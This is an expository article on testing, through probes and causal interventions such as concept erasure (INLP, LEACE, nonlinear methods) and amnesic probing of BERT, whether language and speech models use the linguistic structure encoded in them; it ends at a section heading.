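# Testing by causal intervention whether language and speech models need linguistic structure

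## The question, and why reading a property out does not answer it

Developers train most current language models and speech recognizers end to end, as a single network that goes from raw text or audio to an output with no hand-built linguistic stages in between. Older systems had such stages. A syntax-based translation program worked from a parse of the sentence, and a conventional speech recognizer converted sound to phonemes, then used a pronunciation dictionary to convert phonemes to words. An end-to-end language model learns from plain text with one objective, usually to predict the next word or a hidden one, and an end-to-end recognizer learns from recordings paired with transcripts. Neither kind of training data labels nouns, plurals, phrases or phonemes.

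Traces of such structure nevertheless appear inside the trained networks. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined 25 language models, from the early BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. In the English models, a simple classifier could identify a word's inflection (singular or plural, past or present) from the model's internal state with roughly 90 to 100% accuracy at every depth. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, found speech structure in Wav2Vec 2.0, a network that learns from unlabelled audio by filling in masked stretches of it. They looked for a part of its internal state in which the distances between English vowels match the differences in how a speaker articulates them. The rank correlation between the two reached 0.75, against 0.2 in the untrained network. Networks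 trained on music or environmental sounds did poorly.

Such findings do not show whether the network's output depends on the structure that the classifier finds, or whether the task forced the network to learn that structure. Researchers have tried to answer both questions by changing a model's internal states as it runs and measuring the effect on its output.

### Layers, representations and probes

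A network of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector, or list of numbers, for every word and outputs a revised one. BERT Base has 12 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. A word's vector at a given layer is its representation there. (Strictly, text models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and speech models work on short slices of audio.) A representation typically contains several hundred to several thousand numbers. It reflects the context as well as the word, so "keys" has different representations in "the piano keys" and "the car keys". No single number in a representation has to correspond to a recognized linguistic property.

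A probe is a small classifier that predicts a linguistic property from a model's representations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun when given the representations of the words in "The cat meows for dinner". To build a probe, researchers run the model on linguistically annotated sentences, store the representations at one layer and train the classifier on them, keeping the model frozen. They then score the probe on new sentences.

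The simplest probe is linear. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, it computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the representation, *w* a list of learned weights and *b* a learned offset, and it outputs "plural" if the score is positive. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of representations, and the score measures how far a representation lies along it. A property with many values usually takes several directions, which together span a subspace. Nonlinear probes, usually multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, small networks with a hidden layer of their own), can also find properties with a more tangled encoding. Davies and Khakzar set out the dispute over which kind to prefer: neural networks are highly nonlinear, so they may well encode some properties nonlinearly, but a more expressive probe is also more able to learn the task by itself.

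"Linguistic structure" covers several levels here. Phonemes are the sound units that distinguish words, such as the *b* and *p* of "bat" and "pat". Word classes, or parts of speech, are categories such as noun and verb. Agreement means that one word's form depends on a property of another word. Phrase structure groups words into nested units, so that "the keys to the cabinet" is one phrase with "to the cabinet" inside it. Dependency structure links each word to the word it depends on, forming a tree. The distance between two words is the number of links between them in the tree, and researchers can train a probe to estimate it from the words' vectors.

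### Encoded, used, required

In the sentence opening "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model predicting the next word after "the keys to the cabinet" could do better by using the subject's grammatical number. Three claims about that number are easy to confuse.

- **Encoded.** A probe can tell, from the representation at "cabinet", that the subject is plural.
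- **Used.** This trained model's preference for "are" over "is" depends on that information. If the encoded number changed and all else stayed the same, the preference would change too.
- **Required.** No model could predict words well in such sentences without the number of the subject.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. A model cannot use information that its representations lack, but it may carry information that later layers ignore. One network may depend on subject number while another reaches similar accuracy without it. To say that a task requires a property, we also need a standard for doing the task well. A model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would get "the keys are" right and "the keys to the cabinet are" wrong. Its accuracy would depend on how often other nouns come between subject and verb in the text it is tested on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020)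 point out in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that for most real datasets, nobody has an independent record of which linguistic abilities the task requires, or how much of each.

Work on probes began in the mid-2010s with static word vectors and recurrent translation models. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes that early studies largely took for granted that a model uses the information a probe finds encoded in it. Two papers, from 2019 and 2020, made that assumption hard to defend.

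### Probes that learn arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model then a standard source of word representations, using a large corpus of annotated English news text. For part-of-speech tagging, they built a control task with the same 45 labels but no linguistic content. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one random label, drawn in proportion to how common the real tags are, and used that label in every sentence. If "cat" drew the label for a past-tense verb, every "cat" in the corpus was labeled a past-tense verb. A probe can do well on this task only by recognizing each word and remembering its label.

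Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for dependency links, where the probe must point to the word on which a given word depends. They randomly assigned each vocabulary item one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control the probe's selectivity. Since researchers also use that word for a quality of interventions, "control gap" is less ambiguous.

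| Task and probe (first ELMo layer) | Real labels, % | Arbitrary labels, % | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency link, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency link, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

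The large MLP learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, and it learned meaningless dependency links slightly better than real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Most English words usually take the same tag, so a probe can score high on any representation that lets it identify words, just by learning each word's usual tag. A linear probe scored 96.3% even on an untrained recurrent network placed on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, less than a point below its score on ELMo's trained first layer.

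Comparing layers by control gap instead of accuracy also reversed their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly more accurate tagging than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier studies had taken this as a sign that the first layer held better part-of-speech information. But the second layer had the larger control gap, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that the probe makes use of this.

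Other researchers shared this concern but disputed control tasks as the solution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task bears little resemblance to language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the best possible solver just memorizes each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control gap is misleading. Its method, which poses the probing task to the language model as a prompt, reached 74.48% on arbitrary part-of-speech labels. The control gap would rank it as the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it as the most trustworthy. The paper attributes the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that the representation can't help the probe learn random labels.

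Even so, the check distinguishes cases that raw accuracy does not. In the 25 models Li and Subramani tested, probes recovered a word's dictionary form from the early layers with 80 to 100% accuracy in English, but the control gap was close to zero. For inflection the gap was 40 to 60 percentage points, which is good evidence that modern language models encode number and tense in an easily readable form. The control gap only helps determine whether the probe's accuracy comes from the representation or from the probe itself. Even a perfect gap would not show whether later layers use the property.

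### Models that encode what their task did not need

Ravichander and colleagues studied how the properties a model encodes relate to its training task. They used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept the 102,452 in which both sentences had a singular subject and trained sentence encoders only on these. Because subject number never varied in this training set, it could not help distinguish the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large random sample of the full collection. They then probed both sets of encoders for subject number on separate sentences, splitting the vocabulary so that a probe could not succeed by memorizing which nouns are plural.

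One encoder was a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions and passes on its last state. After this encoder was given singular-only training, a probe predicted subject number from its output with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% after ordinary training and 50% for guessing. The restricted training had not hurt the encoder's performance on its own task. On singular-only test pairs, it scored 66.2% and the comparison encoder scored 64.2%. Results for tense and object number showed the same pattern. For a model that adds up word vectors, a probe for tense scored 82.2% after past-tense-only training and 82.4% after ordinary training.

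Some of the probing accuracy might have come from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with, since these were derived from large amounts of text and already contain a good deal of information about number and tense. Ravichander and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random initial vectors. Accuracy fell, so the pretrained vectors had contributed to it. But it was still nearly the same for encoders trained on singular-only data (68.8%) and ordinary data (69.1%), and well above chance for both.

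The filter relied on an automatic parser, and its labels agreed with the standard ones for subject number only about 88% of the time, so some plural subjects probably remained in the "singular" data. An artificial task in the same paper avoids that problem. The inputs were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and one string "followed from" another if both began with the same letter. The experimenters inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in half of the strings, chosen at random. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could predict from the trained network's states, well above chance, whether a string contained one. Networks with smaller states encoded the *c* less reliably, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the explanation. Training rewards correct answers, and a network with spare capacity can encode irrelevant facts about its input with little effect on its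 accuracy.

The networks in this study were small and predate the transformer design behind current language models, so its numbers do not carry over, but one good counterexample is enough to make the logical point. In the same year, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found in *Amnesic Probing* that probe accuracy for a property in BERT was not correlated with how much word prediction depended on that property.

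Ravichander and colleagues note that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, since a model cannot use what its representations do not contain. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, adds that low accuracy may also mean the probe was too simple to read the encoding.

### How a property and an output can correlate without a path between them

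Both results fit the same causal picture. The input sentence determines both the output and the representation from which a probe decodes the property. This is enough to make the property and the output correlate across sentences. For example, whenever the subject is plural, the probe outputs "plural" and the model predicts "are". The model *uses* the property only if the encoded property itself affects the output, and probe accuracy is the same whether or not it does.

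Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, both +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and the later layers choose between "are" and "is" using only the second number. A probe that used only the first number would always be right, and its output would always match the model's verb. But setting the first number to zero would not change the verb, while setting the second to zero would leave the model with no basis for choosing one.

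Belinkov attributes the problem to the procedure. Researchers train the model, store its representations, and then train the probe on the stored vectors, so the model's own task plays no part in the probing experiment. Deleting every layer above the probed one would not change the probe's score, so the score cannot show what those layers do.

The probe may also have found something else that correlates with the property its designers had in mind. Barez and colleagues mention word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. In the running example, a probe trained on ordinary text might respond to "these" or "many" before the noun and still score highly on subject number.

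Recent work on current architectures finds the same gap for properties that are not linguistic. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight points in their training. At every size, a linear probe could read the variable that decides the correct answer almost perfectly from training step 1,000 onwards. Xun then pushed the representation at a single layer along the probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, this moved the answer no more than pushes in random directions did, and in four others, all early in training, it made the answer worse. Xun deliberately chose a gentle intervention, so a null result does not prove that the model does not use the variable, but it does show that pushing along a direction that predicts a variable well can have little effect on behaviour.

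In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a representation into thousands of more specific features, to analyze a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. Only about 12% of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. An accurate probe can therefore rely largely on features that the model does not use.

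### What an intervention adds

An intervention deliberately changes a representation while the model runs, then lets the rest of the computation continue as usual. The input sentence stays the same, so the common cause can no longer explain a change in the output. If the verb changes when only the encoded grammatical number has changed, the output depends on what the experimenter altered. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes classical probing, which tests whether a hidden vector correlates with a property, from causal probing, which tests whether manipulating the vector changes the model's next-token prediction. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for such causal tests, and credit a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues with first using a trained probe to steer a model's behaviour.

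Experimenters have three ways to alter the encoded number in "the keys to the cabinet".

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property, such as grammatical number, by removing it. Erasure takes out the directions in the model's internal vector from which a probe could predict singular or plural and leaves the rest of the vector in place. If the model was using the subject's number, its preference for "are" over "is" after a plural subject should weaken or vanish. Amnesic probing erases a property in this way and measures how much worse the model becomes at a whole task.

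Researchers can also use a counterfactual edit to move the representation from the plural side to the singular side. If the model uses this information, it should now prefer "is" to "are", which is a more specific prediction than a general drop in performance.

Researchers can also use an interchange intervention, or activation patching, which replaces part of a representation with the matching part that the model computed for another input. The two inputs are usually a minimal pair, which differs only in the property under study, such as "the keys to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinet". If inserting part of the singular phrase's representation makes the model continue the plural phrase with "is" instead of "are", that part carries number in a form the later layers respond to. The inserted values come from the model's own computation, so the experimenter does not have to guess what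 a singular representation looks like.

What an experimenter measures after changing a representation matters as much as the change itself. Li and Subramani also moved representations from one inflection to another, by adding the average difference between, say, past-tense forms and *-ing* forms. They reported high success, but they scored it by whether their probe changed its label. This shows how compactly the models encode inflection. To learn whether a model uses inflection, an experimenter has to let it finish its computation and check which words it produces.

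The results of an intervention can also be misread. As Barez and colleagues note, unchanged performance after an erasure does not show that the model ignores the property, because the model may use a second copy elsewhere in the network. A large drop in performance may come from damage to other information encoded in the same directions. Even a flawless intervention on a trained network is evidence only about that network. Finding out whether a differently trained network could predict "are" just as well without the number of the subject takes evidence from training or from other models.

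## Removing a property from a representation

An erasure algorithm has to make a property unpredictable from the representation *h* while changing *h* as little as possible. Replacing every representation with zeros would erase grammatical number, but it would also erase everything else, so the model's failure would not show whether it needs number.

Most erasure algorithms come from fairness research, where the aim might be to hide a person's gender or race from a classifier that ranks job applicants. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defined the goal that most later work shares, which is to make a set of representations linearly guarded for a property. This means that no linear classifier can predict the property from them better than always guessing the most common value.

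### Iterative nullspace projection

Their algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear probe. The probe's score, *w* · *h* + *b*, depends only on the part of *h* that lies along *w*, so INLP subtracts that part:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h* / *w* · *w*) *w*.

This is the orthogonal projection of *h* onto the nullspace of *w*, the set of vectors whose dot product with *w* is zero. The probe now gives every representation the same score, *b*. But a new probe trained on the projected vectors can usually find another direction that still partly predicts the property. INLP trains this second probe, projects again, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value. For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension. The removed directions are orthogonal to one another, so the rounds combine into a single projection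 matrix.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of static word vectors, using thousands of words that lean male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before erasure and with 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand, for example by taking the difference between "she" and "he". Accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but only to 80.7% after removing ten hand-chosen directions.

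The drawback of INLP is that it can remove many directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, applied 765 INLP projections to remove 45 part-of-speech tags from BERT, whose vectors have only 768 dimensions. Removing so much is likely to destroy a lot of information besides parts of speech.

Guarding also holds only over the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unpredictable across all biographies in a collection but still predictable among those of nurses, and they suggest training each round's classifier on one such group at a time. Likewise, number could be unpredictable across all words but still predictable among pronouns.

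### Directions from class means, and from a game

Mean projection finds its direction without training a classifier. For a binary property it averages the representations of each class, takes the difference *d* between the two averages, and projects once along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*d* · *h* / *d* · *d*) *d*.

The class means then coincide. For a property with more values, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compute one direction per class, the class mean minus the mean of all other data. One of these directions is always redundant, so the method removes at most *k* − 1 dimensions for *k* classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared a single mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP on gender in word vectors. The single projection guarded gender about as well as INLP, and randomly chosen words kept more of their original nearest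 neighbours. However, a few extreme vectors can pull a class mean away from most of its class and tilt the direction that the method removes.

RLACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), looks for a small subspace by setting two players against each other. One adjusts the weights *θ* of a linear classifier to lower its loss. The other adjusts a projection *P*, which removes a fixed number of dimensions, to raise that loss:

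min over *θ*, max over *P*, of the total loss ℓ(*z*, *θ* · *Ph*),

where *z* is the true label. The classifier only ever gets the projected vector *Ph*. The players take turns making gradient steps. Orthogonal projections of a given rank do not form a convex set, which makes the search hard, so during the game RLACE also allows weighted averages of projections, a convex set known as the fantope. At the end it converts the result into a proper projection by keeping the appropriate eigenvectors. The experimenter has to choose the number of dimensions in advance. Unlike INLP, which never revisits a direction it has removed, RLACE can keep improving the whole subspace against a classifier that adapts to it.

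### LEACE: equal means, smallest change

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the search with a formula. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the property with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss function, including the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. The guarantee rests on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the representations of every class have the same mean.

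If every class has the same mean representation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean, so equal means give every class the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the individual scores with that average never raises the loss.

Equal class means are also necessary. If the means differ along some direction, tilting the best constant guess slightly towards the class whose mean lies further along that direction lowers the cross-entropy, so the constant guess is not the best linear classifier.

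Class means are equal exactly when every coordinate of *h* has zero covariance with the label. Many linear edits achieve this, mean projection among them. LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared change to the representations:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the overall mean and *W* = Σ^(−1/2) is the whitening matrix, computed from the covariance Σ of the representations. Whitening makes the representations vary equally in all directions. *P* then projects onto the subspace that covaries with the labels, *W*⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one whitened direction for a binary property.

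Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point of the subspace that remains. Belrose and colleagues observe that guarding determines which directions the edit must send to zero, but leaves open the subspace where the edited points land. LEACE uses this freedom to choose the subspace, and its projection is generally oblique.

### A worked example

Take a representation with two numbers, *h* = (x₁, x₂). Let *s* be +1 for a plural word and −1 for a singular one, with both equally common. Let *f* be the word's frequency and *e* some noise, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let all three be independent. Suppose the network encodes

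x₁ = *s* + *f* and x₂ = *f* + *e*.

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only along axis 1. The data are centred, and their total covariance is Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

Mean projection deletes axis 1, sending (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). RLACE has the same solution when it removes one dimension, because no other orthogonal projection that removes only one dimension makes the means equal. The edit removes number and everything x₁ encoded about frequency.

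For two classes and centred data, LEACE simplifies to

*r*(*h*) = *h* − (*v* · *h* / *v* · *d*) *d*, with *v* = Σ⁻¹*d*.

Only the direction of *d* matters, so let *d* = (1, 0). The inverse of Σ is ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]], so we can take *v* = (2, −1). Then *v* · *h* = 2x₁ − x₂ and *v* · *d* = 2, so LEACE subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the first coordinate, which maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂).

LEACE subtracts x₁ − x₂/2, the part of x₁ that x₂ cannot linearly predict, which contains all the information about number. This leaves x₂/2 on axis 1, the best linear estimate of the word's frequency from x₂. The mean squared change is 1.5, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection. The covariance between the two axes stays at 1 instead of falling to 0, so later layers still receive positively correlated values, as they did in training.

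INLP does worst here. The best linear classifier has weights (2, −1), because subtracting x₂ cancels some of the frequency in x₁. Removing that direction leaves only the line through (1, 2), where the class means still differ. If *f* and *e* are normally distributed, a new classifier can still reach 61% accuracy, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes the only remaining dimension. INLP and LEACE detect number with the same weights, but INLP subtracts along those weights, while LEACE subtracts along the difference between the class means.

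Oblique projections can lengthen vectors. In the example, LEACE sends (0, 2) to (1, 2). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE throughout a deep network, the vectors at some layers grew until the computation failed. They solved this by blending LEACE's matrix with an orthogonal projection matrix. The result keeps the guarantee because any blend of two matrices that guard the property also guards it. Concept scrubbing, their procedure for erasing a property from every layer, fits and applies LEACE at the first layer, passes the edited vectors on, and does the same at each later layer. Fitting LEACE at every layer of the unedited model might leave some of the property in place, because each edit changes the distribution of the vectors that later layers receive.

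### Residualization

LEACE has to work without knowing whether a given word is plural. If the experimenter has the label *z* of every word, a still smaller edit is available. Residualization predicts each coordinate of *h* from the labels by ordinary linear regression and keeps the residual, the part that the regression fails to predict:

*h*′ = *h* − Σ_hz Σ_zz⁺ (*z* − mean of *z*),

where Σ_hz is the covariance between representations and labels and Σ_zz that of the labels. For a categorical property, this means subtracting the word's class mean and adding back the overall mean. Belrose and colleagues call it Oracle LEACE and prove that it is the smallest possible edit that leaves no covariance with the labels.

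In the example, residualization subtracts *s* from x₁ and so leaves the frequency *f* there intact. The table assumes normally distributed *f* and *e*.

| Method | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Best linear accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 92% |
| INLP, one round | (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 × (1, 2) | 1.2 | 61% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | 50% |
| Mean projection or RLACE | (0, x₂) | 2 | 50% |
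| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 50% |
| Residualization | (x₁ − *s*, x₂) | 1 | 50% |

Residualization can also remove several properties at once, and continuous ones such as the loudness of a stretch of speech. But it needs a label for every vector it edits, whereas LEACE, once fitted, runs on unlabelled text. Wrong labels are a particular problem because if a tagger marks a singular noun as plural, residualization pushes the vector further to the singular side.

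### What linear erasure leaves behind

Suppose a network encodes grammatical number in a single coordinate, with singular words at 0 and plural words at either −1 or +1, equally often. Both classes have mean 0, which already satisfies LEACE's condition, so LEACE would leave the coordinate unchanged. But the coordinate's absolute value is still 0 for every singular word and 1 for every plural word. Two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are enough to compute it, and the later layers of a language model contain thousands of nonlinear units.

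The theorem's guarantee covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. In the same example, if the two classes are equally common, a rule that answers "plural" whenever the coordinate exceeds 0.5 is still right 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even when the class means are equal, a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC, which is how well a score ranks members of one class above the other.

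Nonlinear traces of gender remained in the GloVe experiment. A small MLP still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after linear accuracy had fallen to 49.3%. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so failure by one nonlinear probe does not show that the information is gone.

If a model's output stays the same after linear erasure, later layers may have relied on a nonlinear trace of the erased property. Belrose and colleagues doubt that this matters much, citing evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces. Finding a trace with an MLP probe would not refute them, since a model can encode a trace without using it. But because later layers might use such a trace, a null result after linear erasure is weaker evidence than a clear effect.

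### Erasing nonlinear traces

Complete erasure would make the representation statistically independent of the property. Edited vectors for singular and plural words would then have the same distribution, so no probe of any kind could tell them apart. Giving the two groups equal means is a much weaker condition.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) adapts INLP by training a neural network as the probe and moving each vector along that probe's gradient, so the direction of the edit can differ between vectors. Kernel methods instead map the representation into a larger space of derived features, such as products of coordinates, and erase linearly there. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) does this with RLACE's game. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that the guarantee covers only linear classifiers in that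 feature space. Citing earlier work, Belrose and colleagues report that an eraser fitted with one kernel does not protect well against another.

Density matching compares whole distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train an orthogonal projection to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy between the classes. Its square is

MMD² = average *k*(*a*, *a*′) + average *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*),

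where *a* and *a*′ are projected vectors from one class, *b* and *b*′ from the other, and *k* is a similarity score that falls off with distance. With a Gaussian *k*, the quantity is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice training stops short of zero, and then even the means may differ slightly. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore also offer a version that applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first. The experimenter sets how many dimensions to keep, trading completeness against damage.

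Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, trains a series of small networks to minimize a related measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the label. With suitable kernels, it is zero exactly when the representation and the label are independent. On three standard fairness datasets, earlier methods left the hidden attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance, while Obliviator reduced its predictability to about chance.

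Complete erasure damages other information more than linear erasure does. One of those datasets consists of short biographies, from which a classifier must predict each person's profession after the eraser has hidden their gender. With BERT's representations, LEACE lowered the accuracy of a linear profession classifier only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report that once Obliviator has reduced gender prediction to about chance, profession accuracy is about 56%, or 61% if Obliviator also uses the profession labels during erasure. The loss depends partly on the model. Akbari and colleagues found only mild loss with the newer DeepSeek 7B when profession labels were available, and infer that the loss comes more from how a model entangles the two properties than from any necessary link between them.

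Two methods from 2026 define optimal erasure as producing an edited vector that contains no information about the property but, together with the property's value, is enough to reconstruct the original. Simai and colleagues train an encoder that turns *h* into a code and a decoder that rebuilds *h* from the code and the label. Their loss function penalizes reconstruction error and any dependence between code and label. They prove that if the code is independent of the label and reconstruction is perfect, the code retains as much information about *h* as any label-independent code can. When their method reduced gender prediction to around chance, profession could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy, even though the method used no profession labels.

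The theorem applies to a network that has reached the ideal, but does not guarantee that training will reach it. It also assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the property. Grammatical number violates this assumption, since plural nouns tend to occur with words like "these" and "many". In a simulation, Simai and colleagues found that small violations caused only small losses.

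*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) shows that an optimal eraser of this kind must apply a separate invertible map to each class, and that all the maps must produce the same target distribution. The algorithm repeatedly rotates the data and reshapes each coordinate, class by class, until all classes approach the same bell-shaped distribution. It must predict the word's class to choose a map, and the proof assumes that this prediction is always correct. On the biographies, it reduced accuracy at predicting gender to chance and accuracy at predicting profession from 80.0% to 70.2%.

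These results are compatible with a conjecture by Belrose and colleagues that no general method can remove all nonlinear information about a property without destroying other content, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a network could encode the property as a cipher encodes a message, so that an eraser could not find the information to remove it selectively. The 2026 guarantees avoid this case by assuming ideal training or a perfect classifier.

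Such methods are also hard to use for interventions because the model's own later layers must process the edited vector, and they have only ever received ordinary ones. Fairness researchers usually don't face this problem, because they train a new classifier that can adapt to the erased vectors. The code that Simai and colleagues produce is in a new space that the model's later layers cannot process, and decoding it requires a value for the property, which turns the erasure into a counterfactual edit. MUtE's output has the right number of coordinates but a very different distribution. On the GloVe vectors, words kept only 19% of their nearest neighbours, though this was more than with two earlier nonlinear methods. Linear erasers leave more traces of the property, but they return a vector in the model's own space, and it is close to the original if they remove few directions.

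## What happens to word prediction when grammatical information is removed

Elazar and colleagues, who introduced amnesic probing, used INLP to erase one property at a time from the representations of BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words. They then counted how often BERT still output the right word.

### Six properties at BERT's last layer

Two of the six properties were part-of-speech tags, in a coarse set of 12 and a fine set of 45 that also separates singular from plural nouns and past from present verbs. The third was the dependency label, which names a word's relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object. The fourth was the named-entity label, which marks the names of people, places and organizations. The last two were whether a word starts a phrase and whether it ends one. For each property, Elazar and colleagues fitted INLP on 100,000 tokens, applied its projection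 to the vectors from BERT's last layer, and passed the results to the output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary.

They measured the damage in two ways. Word accuracy is the share of positions where the right word gets the highest score. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares BERT's whole probability distribution over words before and after the edit, so it also detects changes that don't change the top word.

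Removing several hundred of BERT's 768 dimensions would harm its predictions whatever those dimensions encoded, so the random control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this does as much damage as the targeted erasure, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues used a similar control when erasing parts of speech from Pythia and LLaMA models of up to 30 billion parameters, because almost any intervention degrades a network somewhat.

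The gold-label control checks whether INLP removed more than its target. Elazar and colleagues attached a short learned vector representing the word's correct label to each edited vector, then retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop. Otherwise, the erasure also removed something else that BERT needed.

BERT's word accuracy before any edit was about 94%. The last three columns give its accuracy after each change.

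| Property | Probe accuracy, % | Directions removed | Property erased, % | Random control, % | Gold labels returned, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
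| Phrase end | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Coarse parts of speech gave the clearest result. Erasing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five. Supplying the gold labels restored the lost accuracy. The divergence was 3.21 after erasure and 0.36 after random removal.

The result for dependency labels is much weaker than the fall to 7% suggests. Random removal lowered accuracy almost as much, and adding the gold labels raised it only to 73.78%, so INLP had removed much more than the labels. Even the 92.68% for fine tags is not a full recovery, because when Elazar and colleagues gave the labels to intact vectors and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose three to four points above the original 94%.

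Erasing phrase boundaries did not harm word prediction, although a probe could detect them with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common answer. BERT's last layer encodes phrase boundaries, but its output layer does not seem to use them.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy and word accuracy after erasure had a rank correlation of 0.085 (*p* = 0.871). With six points, a rank correlation must reach almost 0.9 to be significant, so this result does not rule out a real relationship. The individual cases are better evidence. Probes found phrase starts more easily than dependency labels, but only erasing dependency labels lowered word accuracy.

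### Masked words and earlier layers

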